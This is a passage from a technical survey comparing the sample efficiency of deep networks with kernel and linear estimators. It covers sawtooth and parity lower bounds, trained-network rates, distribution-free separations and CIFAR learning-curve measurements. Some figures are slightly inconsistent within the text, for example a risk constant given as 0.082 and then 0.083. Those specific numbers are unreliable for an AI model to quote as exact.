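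Tian (2025), in *A Class of Random-Kernel Network Models*, only seems to contradict this. Tian claims that composing kernels greatly reduces "sample complexity", but the samples are random features drawn to approximate a kernel, not data points. In the proof, Tian also treats a number of features that is sufficient for the shallow kernel as if it were necessary.

About 98.6% of the sawtooth's variance comes from a single wave with one cycle per tooth, so its squared norm is of order 4^L. Ganguli and Constantinescu therefore conclude that NTK regression needs at least order 4^L/(D²ε²) samples to reach a squared error of ε², while the best method needs only order L⁴/ε², up to logarithms. At L = 12, their table lists 17 million samples for NTK regression and 21,000 for the best method, a ratio of 810. In the text they give the ratio as about 10 million, but that figure is the kernel's requirement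 alone.

However, the 4^L is too high. The proof takes a lower bound for the hardest function of a given kernel norm and applies it to one particular function, and that bound itself grows too fast with the norm. To fit the sawtooth, ridge regression has to keep all frequencies up to about 2^L, which means about 2^L coefficients, and noise adds an error of order σ²/n for each. With a well-chosen λ, order 2^L samples are therefore enough for any fixed target error, up to a logarithm. The same scaling holds without noise, because the kernel then joins neighbouring data points by roughly straight lines, and a modest number of points per tooth gives a good fit.

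The kernel's requirement is still exponential in L, but the gap appears only at larger L. With constants set to one, 4^L exceeds L⁴ for every L above 4, while 2^L exceeds it only above L = 16.

### One kernel or every linear estimator

Ridge regression avoids this problem if its kernel is tuned to the right frequency. For example, the kernel 1 + cos(2π·2^(L−1)·(x − x′)) can fit only a constant and waves with one cycle per tooth. With this kernel, the squared error is about 0.0012 from the missing harmonics, plus about 3σ²/n from noise. If L is unknown but at most 40, cross-validation only has to choose among 40 kernels. The sawtooth alone therefore separates deep networks from the NTK, but not from linear estimators in general.

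A bound for all linear estimators requires a class with many different functions. Once the inputs are fixed, every prediction of a linear estimator is a weighted sum of the same n functions φ₁, …, φₙ. A lemma in *Compositional Approximation Can Strictly Outperform Superpositional Approximation* (Elbrächter and Petersen, 2026) shows that an n-dimensional space cannot come close to every member of a much larger orthogonal family. The calculation behind the lemma shows that, for N orthogonal functions of equal norm, the average squared error is at least 1 − n/N times their squared norm.

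Stretching the sawtooth supplies such a family. This extension is not in either paper. Let the target be g_L(cx) with an unknown c between ½ and 1, which the deep network can produce by changing its first-layer weights. By varying c, we obtain triangle waves with every whole number of teeth from just above 2^(L−2) up to 2^(L−1). Their main waves are orthogonal, and no harmonic of one coincides with the main wave of another. The rule then gives every linear estimator a worst-case risk of at least

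0.082·(1 − n/2^(L−2)),

where 0.083 is the risk of always guessing ½. No kernel chosen in advance can escape this bound, and the NTK's requirement of about 2^L samples is close to the best that a linear estimator can do. At L = 40, a linear estimator needs more than 100 billion samples just to halve the risk of the constant guess. The network's entropy divided by n falls to 0.01 at about 40 million samples.

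A classical method can also learn this class quickly, by trying every frequency and keeping the one that fits best. This method is nonlinear, but using it requires knowing that the target is a triangle wave. Any small network that can represent the target is deep.

### Composition against superposition

Wavelet thresholding is nonlinear, but its estimate is still a superposition, a weighted sum of elements from a fixed dictionary. Elbrächter and Petersen ask whether such sums can always approximate functions as efficiently as networks can. They allow the sum M terms and the network M nonzero weights. The sum may use only the first π(M) elements of the dictionary, where π is a polynomial, because an unlimited dictionary could contain every target. The network's weights may also grow only polynomially with M, and its depth only like a power of log M. Either approximation then takes about M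 bits to store, up to logarithmic factors. The approximation rate is the largest γ for which the worst root-mean-square error over the class falls like M^(−γ), ignoring logarithms.

Their theorem concerns classes that contain huge families of nearly orthogonal functions. For every large m, the family must have at least 2^(m^a) members for some fixed a > 0, each of size m^(−μ), and the correlation between any two must be at most of order m^(−ν). The approximation rate of a superposition is then at most

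1/2 + μ/ν.

The proof works because a sum of M terms must have a correlation of at least order M^(−1/2) with one of the dictionary elements it uses. A single element can correlate that strongly with only about M members of a nearly orthogonal family. The sum may draw on only polynomially many elements, so these elements cannot cover a family whose size grows faster than any polynomial.

This argument requires a Riesz dictionary, in which large terms cannot nearly cancel one another. Orthonormal wavelet bases qualify, but redundant collections such as curvelets do not. Elbrächter and Petersen think the restriction is technical. The theorem does not cover networks with one hidden layer either, because ReLU units with nearly equal thresholds can almost cancel.

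The examples are again composed tent maps. Each is a composition of k functions, and each of these functions has a tent on about m^α of the interval's m parts, with α below ½. Each function has its own choice of parts. If two choices of four parts share one part, the correlation between their functions is 1/4. After three such compositions it is 1/64. Each composition brings the functions closer to orthogonal, while the number of weights remains of order m^α for any fixed k.

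If any two choices share at most m^β parts, the network's approximation rate is at least μ/α, and the rate for a Riesz dictionary is at most 1/2 + μ/(k(α − β)). With α = 0.4, β = 0.1, k = 100 and μ = 10, these bounds are 25 and 0.83. If μ = √k, then as k increases, the network's rate grows without limit, while the bound for dictionaries falls towards 1/2.

### Why this is not yet a learning gap

An approximation rate describes the best network for a known function, but a learner has only samples of it. In these examples the difference is drastic. Each function is zero except on a share m^(−k(1−α)) of the interval, and on that small part it may be very tall. If we choose m so that this share is about 1/n, all n inputs can miss such a function, just as they can miss a narrow wavelet spike. Every method, including a network with ideal training, therefore has a rate exponent of at most

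2μ / (k(1 − α)).

For the numbers above, this is 1/3. If the usual balance with entropy turned an approximation rate of 25 into a learning rate, the exponent would be 50/51. When μ = √k and k grows, the learning exponent goes to zero for every method, even though the approximation gap becomes arbitrarily large.

Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, proved the more general result that no algorithm using point samples, whether deterministic or randomised, can in general achieve the approximation rates of neural networks. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (2025) explains that n point values are not enough to determine n network parameters when the error is measured as the largest difference at any input.

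The usual risk inequality turns bounds on approximation error into bounds on learning error when the functions are bounded and the risk is an average over the inputs. Both conditions hold for the stretched sawtooths, so their gap applies to learning as well as approximation, provided that training finds the minimum.

### Smooth waves, parities and a failed fit

Ganguli and Constantinescu tested trained networks against the NTK on three kinds of target. The first was a smooth wave, cos(kπz), with k from 1 to 5 and no noise. The network had one hidden layer of 2,048 units. With 50 samples and k = 1, its error was 2.5·10⁻⁶, compared with 3.4·10⁻⁵ for the NTK. With 5,000 samples, the NTK had the lower error, about 10⁻¹¹ compared with 10⁻⁷ for the network. As they expected for targets without high frequencies, the difference did not grow with k.

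The second target was a sparse parity, the product of k of the d inputs, each of which is 1 or −1. Always guessing zero gives an error of 1. The network had one hidden layer of 512 units, and the table shows medians over three runs.

| Inputs d | Factors k | Samples | NTK error | Network error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 5,000 | 0.76 | 0.00005 |
| 30 | 4 | 5,000 | 1.07 | 0.00028 |
| 30 | 4 | 10,000 | 1.01 | 0.0000003 |
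| 50 | 4 | 5,000 | 1.09 | 0.068 |

The paper's abstract describes the network's advantage as four to six orders of magnitude. That fits the best cases, but in the last row the advantage is only a factor of 16.

Any linear estimator would fail on some of these parities, not just the NTK. There are 27,405 ways to choose four inputs out of 30, and the corresponding products are orthogonal. By the dimension rule, a linear estimator with 10,000 samples therefore has an error of at least 0.63 on some of them. The network did better because it found the relevant inputs, so this experiment does not show a benefit of depth. A product of four signs depends only on their sum, which makes it a ridge function with a zigzag profile, and a few units in one hidden layer can represent it.

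Training failed on the third target, the sawtooth itself. For L from 5 to 8, Ganguli and Constantinescu tried networks with up to 2L layers and 256 units per layer, residual connections, smooth activations and several optimisers. Every configuration ended with an error of about 1/12, no better than always guessing ½. The configurations they list include starting from the exact sawtooth weights, which is puzzling because that network has no error to begin with.

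At L = 5 the sawtooth has only 16 peaks. With little noise, kernel ridge regression should fit it from a few hundred samples, so it would probably beat the trained networks at this size. Ganguli and Constantinescu attribute the networks' failure to optimisation rather than a lack of data.

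## Networks trained by gradient descent

Nearly all the network rates so far assume that training finds the empirical risk minimiser. Gradient descent may not find it, and on the sawtooth it did no better than a constant guess. Theorists have proved rates for trained networks, but mostly on functions that linear estimators learn equally fast, or with a training time that may grow exponentially. The best evidence that trained networks learn faster than linear estimators comes from hierarchical functions of Gaussian inputs and from a 2026 theorem that holds for every input distribution.

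### Why the minimum may be out of reach

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the current error times the derivative of the network's output with respect to that weight, averaged over the data. The true function affects this average only through its correlation with this derivative.

Suppose the true function is one of N orthogonal waves, like those that make linear estimators perform poorly on ridge functions. If the waves and the derivative all have size 1, the squared correlations of the derivative with the N waves sum to at most 1, so their average is at most 1/N. With N = 100,000, a typical correlation is about 0.003, and distinguishing it from noise takes about 100,000 samples.

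For waves of frequency up to K and height 1/K, which have bounded slope, N is of order K^d and detection takes order K^(d+2) samples. Missing a wave leaves a risk of order K^(−2). This heuristic estimate gives gradient descent an exponent of about 2/(d + 2) on the worst ridge functions, no better than a linear estimator's, unless the network is large enough to try a large fraction of the directions at random. The empirical risk minimiser has an exponent of 2/3 on the same functions. *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* shows more rigorously that gradient methods generally perform poorly on periodic ridge functions, even if the inputs have a smooth distribution such as a Gaussian.

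Gradient-based training can also fail for deep networks. *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* (2019) constructs data distributions that deep networks can express efficiently and shallow ones cannot, but that gradient-based algorithms fail to learn. The paper recommends scepticism towards any argument for depth that leaves out optimisation.

Kohler, Krzyżak and Molinero Römer (2026) recount in *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data* that several groups proved in 2018 and 2019 that gradient descent reaches a global minimum of the training error when the network has far more weights than there are samples. But Kohler and Krzyżak showed in 2021 that the resulting estimates do not generalise well.

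Suppose, for example, that a network with one input fits every noisy observation exactly and joins neighbouring observations with straight lines. A fraction t of the way between two observations, the noise contributes a variance of ((1 − t)² + t²)·σ², which averages 2σ²/3. The risk stays near this value however many samples there are. The earlier theorems avoid this by limiting the number or size of the weights. Gradient descent can reach the minimum in classes too large for those theorems, but nobody has shown that it does so in the smaller classes they cover.

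### Rates for trained networks

Kohler and Krzyżak (2025), in *Statistically guided deep learning*, prove a rate for a network that gradient descent actually fits. The network is a weighted sum of many small subnetworks with sigmoid units. The input weights start at random values between −A and A, the inner weights at random values between −B and B, and the output weights at zero. For subnetworks of depth L and any small ε > 0, the risk is at most a constant times the sum of an approximation error and

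A^d · B^((L−1)d) / n^(1−ε).

For functions with β derivatives, setting A to about n^(1/(2β+d)) and keeping B constant gives the rate n^(−2β/(2β+d)+ε), which is the minimax rate apart from ε. The range of the starting weights, A, acts like the inverse of a kernel's bandwidth, so a larger A lets the network fit finer detail but also more noise.

A 2024 theorem by Kohler gives the same rate, but nobody could compute its estimate. For functions of one variable with bounded slope, the theorem requires the number of subnetworks to grow faster than n^186, which is 10^372 for 100 samples. The 2025 method uses the data to search for a step size and number of steps for which the gradients become small, the final training error is not much above its average during training, and the weights stay close to their starting values.

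The starting weights had a large effect in a simulation with 100 observations and one input. A network with four layers of 20 units and a standard initialisation fitted a constant. With A = 1,000, B = 20 and initial output weights of zero, networks of the same kind followed the true function. Kohler and Krzyżak report that their complete method had lower errors than standard regression estimates, including other neural networks, on simulated functions of one variable.

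These theorems do not show an advantage over linear estimators, because good kernel methods already reach the rate n^(−2β/(2β+d)) on the same functions. The proofs also rely on the inner weights staying close to their random starting values, so gradient descent in effect fits only the output weights. Kohler and colleagues remark that training the inner weights is not important in this line of work. If the inner weights were exactly fixed, gradient descent on the squared error for a set number of steps would be a linear estimator.

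Their 2026 paper extends the rate to data collected over time, if the dependence between observations decays exponentially. If the inputs lie on a surface of dimension d*, then d* replaces d in the exponent. The same replacement holds for a local average, at least for functions of bounded slope, because a window of radius h then contains about n·h^(d*) observations.

For functions built in stages, the empirical risk minimiser does have a proven advantage. Kohler and colleagues write that even for independent data, nobody knows whether gradient descent can achieve the same faster rate without a network size or number of steps that grows exponentially with n.

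### Adding noise to escape local minima

A different training method does come with a proven advantage over every linear estimator. Suzuki and Akiyama (2020), in *Benefit of deep learning with non-convex noisy gradient descent*, assume that the true function is itself a network, often called a teacher. It has one hidden layer with infinitely many units,

f(x) = Σₘ m^(−2a) · wₘ · σₘ(uₘ·x + cₘ),

where σₘ is a sigmoid of width m^(−2b) and height m^(−2bs). The weights of unit m have size at most m^(−γ), and the output weight also passes through a function that keeps it bounded. Later units are therefore sharper but contribute less.

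The learner fits a network of the same form. At each step it follows the gradient of the training error plus a squared penalty that is stronger on later units, then adds a small amount of Gaussian noise to every weight. The noise lets the weights leave a poor local minimum. After enough steps, their distribution is close to a Bayesian posterior, which favours weights with a low training error and a low penalty. Suzuki and Akiyama use this to bound the risk without assuming that training finds the global minimum. For γ < a + ½ the exponents are

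- γ/(a + 1) for the trained network, plus an error that vanishes with more and smaller steps;
- at most (2B + d)/(2B + 2d) for linear estimators, up to an arbitrarily small amount, where B = (a + (s + 1)b)/(b − γ/2) and s is at least 3.

The number of inputs d does not affect the network's exponent. With a = γ = 3, b = 12, s = 3 and d = 10, the network's exponent is 0.75, while that of linear estimators is at most 0.66. (The paper gives B as 17/3 for these parameters, but its formula gives 34/7. This does not change the conclusion.) The bound on the linear exponent comes from the convex hull, so it cannot fall below ½ in any dimension.

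This advantage in the exponent could appear only at sample sizes far beyond any real data set. In the example, the teacher's second unit contributes at most 2^(−81) to the function, so the target is essentially one smooth sigmoid, which a kernel method can also learn well.

The other weakness is training time. The result no longer assumes a perfect optimiser, but the algorithm it uses instead may take too long to run. The number of steps needed grows exponentially as the noise shrinks, and the theorem uses noise with a variance of order 1/n. Suzuki and Akiyama call the algorithm tractable, but acknowledge that its running time could be exponential in the sample size.

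### Depth on hierarchical functions

The teacher network had only one hidden layer. Studies of gradient training with more layers have used functions whose structure suits depth. In 2022, Safran and Lee proved that gradient descent can train a network with two layers of nonlinear units to learn whether a point lies inside a ball, under input distributions for which one layer would need exponentially many units. In 2023, Nichani, Wang and their colleagues showed that a network with two hidden layers, the first random and fixed, can learn functions g(xᵀAx) from a number of samples polynomial in d. Here g is a function of one variable and xᵀAx is an unknown quadratic form.

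Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, also train the first layer. Their inputs are Gaussian in d dimensions, and the target has three stages:

- A matrix W projects the input onto d^ε hidden directions, with ε between 0 and 1.
- A polynomial P of degree k acts on each of these projections, and a weighted sum of the results gives a single number h.
- A function g of one variable turns h into the output.

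In the main example, ε = ½, P combines a quadratic and a cubic term, and g is the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth S-shaped function. The table gives the order of the number of samples each method needs, along with its value for d = 1,000 when constants are set to one.

| Method | Samples needed to beat a constant guess | What it can then fit | Next improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression | d² = 1,000,000 | the quadratic part | the cubic part, at d³ = 1,000,000,000 |
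| One hidden layer | d^1.5 ≈ 32,000 | the quadratic and cubic parts | terms of degree six, at d³ |
| Two hidden layers | d^1.5 ≈ 32,000 | the whole function | none needed |

A kernel has to allow for every quadratic function of the d inputs, and there are about d²/2 orthogonal ones. The same count applies to every linear estimator if the hidden directions and their weights are random. A network can instead learn W, which has d·√d entries. It then works with only √d hidden variables, and a cubic function of these has about (√d)³ = d^1.5 coefficients.

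A network with one hidden layer still has to fit g(h) as a polynomial in √d variables, and each additional degree multiplies the number of samples needed by √d. A second hidden layer can learn h itself, which leaves only g, a function of one variable that takes few samples to fit.

Dandi and colleagues prove the result for two hidden layers, but only for a specific training procedure. It trains the first layer on fresh data while keeping each unit's weight vector at length 1. It then resets the second layer and takes one large step, rescaled using the covariance of the first layer's outputs. Finally, it fits the output weights by ridge regression. They prove that the error vanishes as d grows, but give no rate in n. The figures for one hidden layer come from a heuristic argument that counts parameters.

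The theorem also does not cover the main example, which uses the hyperbolic tangent. One condition requires g to have no component along the Hermite polynomials of degree 2 to k, a standard orthogonal family for Gaussian inputs, but the hyperbolic tangent has a component of degree 3. Dandi and colleagues regard this condition as technical. A more basic condition requires g to correlate with h, since otherwise the early gradients contain too little information. Dandi and colleagues give an example that violates this condition, the sign of a product of three such features.

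In simulations of the main example, the methods ranked as predicted. Kernel ridge regression started to beat a constant guess at about d²/2 samples, and both kinds of network did so at about d^1.5. The network with two hidden layers reached an error below the theoretical limit for networks with one. Training all layers together, as is usual, worked about as well as training them in turn. The hidden layers began to align with W and h at about d^1.5 samples. The network with one hidden layer had a twenty-fifth as many units as the first layer of the deeper network, so the gap between the two may partly reflect size.

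### Feature learning without a network

Kernels do poorly on the hierarchical target because their measure of similarity is fixed. But even a poor kernel fit can help identify which features matter. In *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels*, Malach, Kamath and colleagues (2021) found that under certain conditions, gradient descent reaches a small error only if a related tangent kernel does at least somewhat better than guessing.

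Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions*, use a weak kernel fit to build a better kernel. Their method starts with equal weights on all d input coordinates and repeats these steps:

1. Rescale each coordinate by the square root of its weight and fit kernel ridge regression to fresh data.
2. For each coordinate, average the squared derivative of the fitted function over the data.
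3. Use these averages as the new weights, after adding a small constant so that no coordinate disappears completely, and rescale them to sum to d.

One test function is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂x₃, with d = 200 inputs that are each 1 or −1. Ordinary kernel ridge regression has a large error even with d² = 40,000 samples, because it cannot fit the product x₁x₂x₃. But the derivatives of the fitted function are enough to identify the first three coordinates with about 24 samples, since those coordinates also appear in the linear terms. A second fit that emphasises these coordinates can learn the product much more easily.

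Features can also emerge one after another. In the function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, the linear terms reveal only x₁ and x₂. Once the kernel gives these two more weight, x₃ becomes detectable, and then x₄. With 500 input variables, the method found all four from roughly 270 samples.

The leap complexity of a function measures how hard this process is. It is the smallest k for which the terms can be ordered so that each adds at most k new coordinates. Both test functions have leap complexity 1, while the product x₁x₂x₃x₄ alone has leap complexity 4. For uniform inputs on the hypercube, Zhu and colleagues prove that the kernel method succeeds in a fixed number of rounds with slightly more than d^(k−1/2) samples per round. Earlier theory gives about d^max(k−1, 1) steps for gradient-trained networks with one hidden layer. The kernel method's guarantee is better by a factor of √d at k = 1,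 and the network's is better by the same factor for larger k.

Zhu and colleagues found in experiments that re-weighted kernels usually had lower errors than fully connected networks and never did much worse. To make the comparison fair, they tried networks with two to six layers, three widths and two learning rates, and reported the best result.

The method of Zhu and colleagues re-fits a kernel with coordinate weights learned from the outputs. The lower bounds for linear estimators do not cover such methods, so there is no contradiction. The method also shows that feature learning does not require a neural network. It can only rescale the given coordinates, so it cannot isolate an unknown direction that mixes many of them. Recursive feature machines, on which it is based, learn a full matrix and can isolate such a direction.

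### Does the advantage depend on the inputs?

All the guarantees for feature learning above assume Gaussian or uniform inputs. Analysts do not choose the input distribution, but it can determine whether gradient descent succeeds. For example, *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent* (Karchmer and Malach, 2025) notes that parities, which are products of some of the inputs, can be extremely difficult for networks to learn when the input values 1 and −1 are equally likely, but much easier when one value is more common.

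Feldman, Kamath and Srebro (2026), in *Is the Power of Deep Learning over Linear Models Inherently Distribution Dependent?*, therefore asked whether the advantage survives if training must work for every input distribution. Their problem, posed at the learning theory conference COLT, is whether a linear model can learn every class of functions with values 1 and −1 that gradient descent on an ordinary network can learn under every distribution.

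Here a linear model predicts with the sign of a weighted sum of fixed features. The dimension complexity of a class is the smallest number of features that lets such a model represent every function in the class exactly. On two bits, for example, the features 1, x₁ and x₂ are enough for AND and OR but not for XOR. With x₁x₂ added, the model can represent all 16 functions. If the dimension complexity is small, a linear model can learn the class from few samples under any distribution. *VALG* (2026), a paper on an AI system for theoretical research, gives a precise version of the question, which is whether the dimension complexity is always at most a constant times the number of training steps times the number of parameters.

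The question has to exclude contrived networks. Parities on d bits have a dimension complexity exponential in d, yet Gaussian elimination, the usual method for solving linear equations, learns them quickly. A network designed to simulate Gaussian elimination would therefore make the answer trivial.

Patel answered a related question in *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity* (September 2026). The input has m blocks of m² bits each. Each block has its own conjunction, a condition that certain bits are on and others off, and the output is 1 if at least one of the m conjunctions holds. The learner knows the blocks but not the conjunctions. An earlier result by Razborov and Sherstov implies that the dimension complexity of this class is at least 2^(cm) for some constant c > 0.

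Patel's learner uses statistical queries, which return approximate averages over the input distribution instead of individual examples. If the outputs 1 and −1 are about equally common, at least one conjunction must hold with probability 1/(3m) or more. That conjunction alone predicts the output with accuracy at least ½ + 1/(5m), because it is right on every input with output −1 and whenever it holds. A recent algorithm can find a nearly equally good predictor within one block, and boosting, a standard way of combining many weak predictors, reduces the error to 1%. The total complexity is 2^(m^(2/3)), with logarithmic factors in the exponent.

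### A trained network that works for every distribution

Statistical queries are only a rough model of gradient descent, so Patel's result did not settle the question for networks. *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, 2026) settled it in October for the same class of functions. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and each unit receives the bits of a single block together with their negations. Training takes one step on the hidden layer, using only the sign of each gradient and adding random noise to the thresholds. Stochastic gradient descent then solves the convex problem of fitting the output weights.

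The proof shows how that single step creates useful features:

- The noise makes a few units respond only to a small set U of training examples with output 1. For such a unit, the step adds 1 to the weight of every bit or negated bit that is on in at least one example in U.
- Exactly m² of these bits and negations are on in any input. Up to a small error, the unit's input is therefore a constant minus the number that are on now but were off throughout U. The unit has become a counter.
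- If the block's conjunction holds in every example in U, anything that violates it was off throughout U, so the counter includes every violation. With about m²/r examples, U can be chosen so that inputs satisfying the conjunction rarely have a count above r.
- A polynomial of degree about √r can equal 1 when there are no violations and stay close to 0 for 1 to r violations. Weighted sums of the counters can approximate this polynomial and so recognise the conjunction.

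Units that respond to the right set U are rare, so the network must be very wide. The logarithm of the required width grows like m²/r for finding these units and like √r for building the polynomial. Both equal m^(2/3) when r = m^(4/3), so the total training time is exp(Õ(m^(2/3))), where Õ hides logarithmic factors. The dimension complexity, by comparison, is 2^Ω(m), meaning at least 2^(cm) for some constant c > 0. If training takes time R, a linear model therefore needs at least R^Ω((log R)^(1/3)) features, which is more than any fixed power of R. The advantage of learned features therefore does not depend on a favourable input distribution.

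The advantage is far from practical. With all constants set to one, the bound on training time falls below 2^m only when m exceeds about 100 million. The network also has the correct blocks built in, and it has only one hidden layer, so the result provides no evidence about depth.

Barzilai's theorem concerns computation rather than the statistical rates of the earlier sections. Each bit can appear in its block's conjunction as is, appear negated, or be absent, so the class has at most 3^(m³) functions. Any rule that picks a function from the class that fits all the data needs only about 1.1·m³/ε samples for an error of ε, under any input distribution. For m = 10 and an error of 1%, that is about 110,000 samples. The difficulty is finding such a function in a reasonable time. The lower bound on the number of features does not imply that linear models need many samples, since kernel methods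 routinely use more features than samples.

Dimension complexity is also a strict measure, because it requires one set of features to represent every function in the class exactly. Karchmer and Malach proved that if a form of mini-batch gradient descent learns a class under every distribution, then random features can approximate most functions in the class. The number of features needed is polynomial in the number of steps, the number of parameters and the precision of the gradients. This is compatible with Barzilai's theorem, because approximating most functions can take far fewer features than representing all of them exactly.

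## Measured comparisons on real data

On photographs, trained networks usually outperform the kernels derived from their own architecture. In a 2022 measurement, the networks' error also fell faster with sample size, but the exponents of the two rates differed by only about 0.1, much less than in most of the theorems. On small tabular datasets, fixed kernels often do better than ordinary fully connected networks, and kernels with added feature learning do even better.

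### Image classification

Most of the image comparisons use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as dogs and trucks. The experimenters treat classification as regression by giving each picture ten target values, 0.9 for the correct class and −0.1 for the others, and fitting them by squared error. The predicted class is the one with the largest output. Kernel regression is a linear estimator up to that last step.

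Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, found a way to compute the exact NTK of a convolutional network and compared it with the trained network. They trained the network without aids such as weight decay and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training pictures. With 11 layers and global average pooling, which averages each feature over the whole picture, the network classified 82.9% of the test pictures correctly and the kernel 77.4%. Without pooling, the kernel was more accurate at 3, 4 and 6 layers, and the network at 11 and 21. From 3 to 21 layers, the network's accuracy rose from 60% to 76%, while the kernel's stayed between 64% and 66%.

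Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, also varied the training methods. Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, gave the kernels far more augmented data. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracies from both papers, in per cent. For plain training, it gives the accuracy of the better of two kernels, the NTK and the kernel that describes training only the last layer.

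| Architecture | Network, plain | Kernel, plain | Network, augmented and tuned | Kernel, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 47.8 | 58.6 | 69.4 | 64.1 |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 60.7 | 66.8 | 85.6 | 81.3 |
| Convolutional, global pooling | 80.6 | 78.0 | 86.7 | 84.8 |
| Myrtle, a ten-layer convolutional design | – | – | 96.0 | 91.2 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that kernels outperform fully connected networks, but their figures show this only without data augmentation. Their results also suggest why tuning improves networks so much. A large learning rate and weight decay both move the weights far from their starting values, so the network no longer behaves like its NTK. For the convolutional network without pooling, these two changes and early stopping raised accuracy from 60.7% to 77.5%, well above the kernel. The fully connected network reached only 55.4% with the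 same changes, so leaving the kernel regime is not always enough to beat the kernel.

The best kernel improved quickly over these years. *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019) reached 89% by averaging over small shifts of each picture and adding mirror images, matching AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom in 2012. Adlam and colleagues' 91.2% was the highest published accuracy for a pure kernel method in 2023. They used 20 versions of each training picture, a million in all, and their error was still more than twice the network's.

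The difference nearly disappeared in some of their other experiments. CIFAR-5m is a much larger set of pictures, generated by a model trained on CIFAR-10. A kernel fitted to 1.6 million of them classified 89.5% of new ones correctly, compared with 89.4% for ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network. Both methods may have been close to the highest achievable accuracy if some of the generated pictures do not match their labels. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training pictures in 200 classes, the kernel reached 44.7%, compared with 43.1% and 45.4% for two networks trained without augmentation.

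Results outside images were mixed. In one experiment, the kernel predicted how well variants of a virus protein work. It ranked them better than the best published method on three of six data splits and worse on the other three. On a set of about 400,000 molecules, its average precision was 0.265. Comparable finite-width graph networks reached 0.202 and 0.227, but the best specialised network reached 0.301.

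### Exponents or only constants?

Accuracy at a single sample size cannot show whether a network has a better exponent or only a better constant. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, therefore measured learning curves. They used the task of telling dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, which has enough images to vary the sample size widely. They trained a Myrtle network and its tangent kernels with the same optimiser and fitted a power law in the sample size n to each test error curve.

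| Method | Fitted exponent | Growth in data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 10 times |
| NTK, infinite width | 0.213 | 26 times |
| NTK at the starting weights, finite width | 0.185 | 42 times |

The network therefore improves the exponent, not just the constant. Under these fits, the ratio of the kernel's error to the network's grows by a factor of 1.9 for every thousandfold increase in data.

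The network's exponent stayed above the kernel's in several checks. It ranged from 0.262 to 0.333 across learning rates and was about 0.28 for networks a quarter as wide and 16 times as wide. Removing momentum, random batches or early stopping did not bring it down to the kernel's either. With the sample fixed at 4,000 pictures, widening the network first improved its accuracy, then lowered it towards that of the infinite-width kernel, as NTK theory predicts.

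Vyas and colleagues also traced the gain to feature learning. They trained a network on n pictures, extracted its tangent kernel after training, and fitted that kernel to the same pictures. The kernel's learning curve closely matched the network's, so the change in the kernel during training accounts for the network's advantage. The extracted kernel kept improving as they trained the network on more pictures, up to about a million. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) similarly found that adding data changes how the tangent kernel develops during training.

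A kernel extracted after training on 64,000 pictures and then frozen had lower errors than the original kernel, but its exponent was only about 0.10. The exponent may be low partly because the kernel had already used 64,000 labels before being fitted to a smaller sample. Still, a network that keeps learning features from new data eventually outperforms one that stopped at a fixed sample size.

These experiments compare a network only with its own kernels, but choosing a better kernel can also improve the exponent. Adlam and colleagues measured learning curves on CIFAR-5m over almost six orders of magnitude in sample size. The exponent rose from the fully connected kernel to the convolutional kernel, and again to the Myrtle kernel. On Tiny ImageNet, it also rose with image resolution. The exponent therefore depends on how well the kernel suits images as well as on whether the method learns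 features.

All these exponents are far below 1. On real photographs, Arora and colleagues' 11-layer kernel with pooling had an error of 48.1% with 2,000 training pictures and 22.6% with all 50,000, which implies an exponent of roughly 0.23. Language models learn even more slowly by this measure. Kaplan and colleagues fitted an exponent of about 0.095 to their prediction loss in 2020, so halving the loss would take roughly 1,500 times as much text.

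The theorems concern squared risk, but the experiments measure classification error and prediction loss. If the squared risk falls with exponent r, the excess classification error is only guaranteed to fall with exponent r/2, although it can fall faster when the classes are well separated. The measured exponents therefore cannot be compared directly with theoretical ones, such as the 1/2 and 1 for step functions, but they can show which method improves faster on the same task.

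### Is the target really sparse?

Pictures often have few large coefficients in a wavelet basis, but this sparsity matters only when the picture itself is the unknown function, as in removing noise from a photograph. In classification, the unknown function takes a whole picture (3,072 numbers for CIFAR-10) and returns a label, and it need not be sparse just because the pictures are.

Hayakawa and Suzuki do not give a measured p for noise removal. The idealised picture with curved edges has p = 1 and an exponent of 1/2 in a wavelet basis. Grass, fur and other textures add many coefficients of moderate size, so most photographs should have a higher p and a lower exponent. A very small p, which produces the widest gaps in one dimension, is therefore unlikely for photographs in this basis. Curvelets would reduce the idealised picture's p to 2/3, but they would not remove the texture.

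*A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) measures a quantity similar to the tail index β for a classification task, separating living things from objects in CIFAR-5m. The basis consisted of the eigenfunctions of a residual network's initial NTK, sorted from easiest to hardest for the kernel. The first k eigenfunctions left a share of about k^(−0.15) of the target unexplained, so halving that share takes about 100 times as many eigenfunctions.

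If we take 0.15 as β, the formula β/(1 + β) gives an exponent of 0.13 for truncating the series with noisy outputs. From the same measurements, we can predict that the linearised network's loss falls as the computing budget to the power −0.05, so halving the loss would take about a million times the computation. Networks that learned features had lower losses for the same computation.

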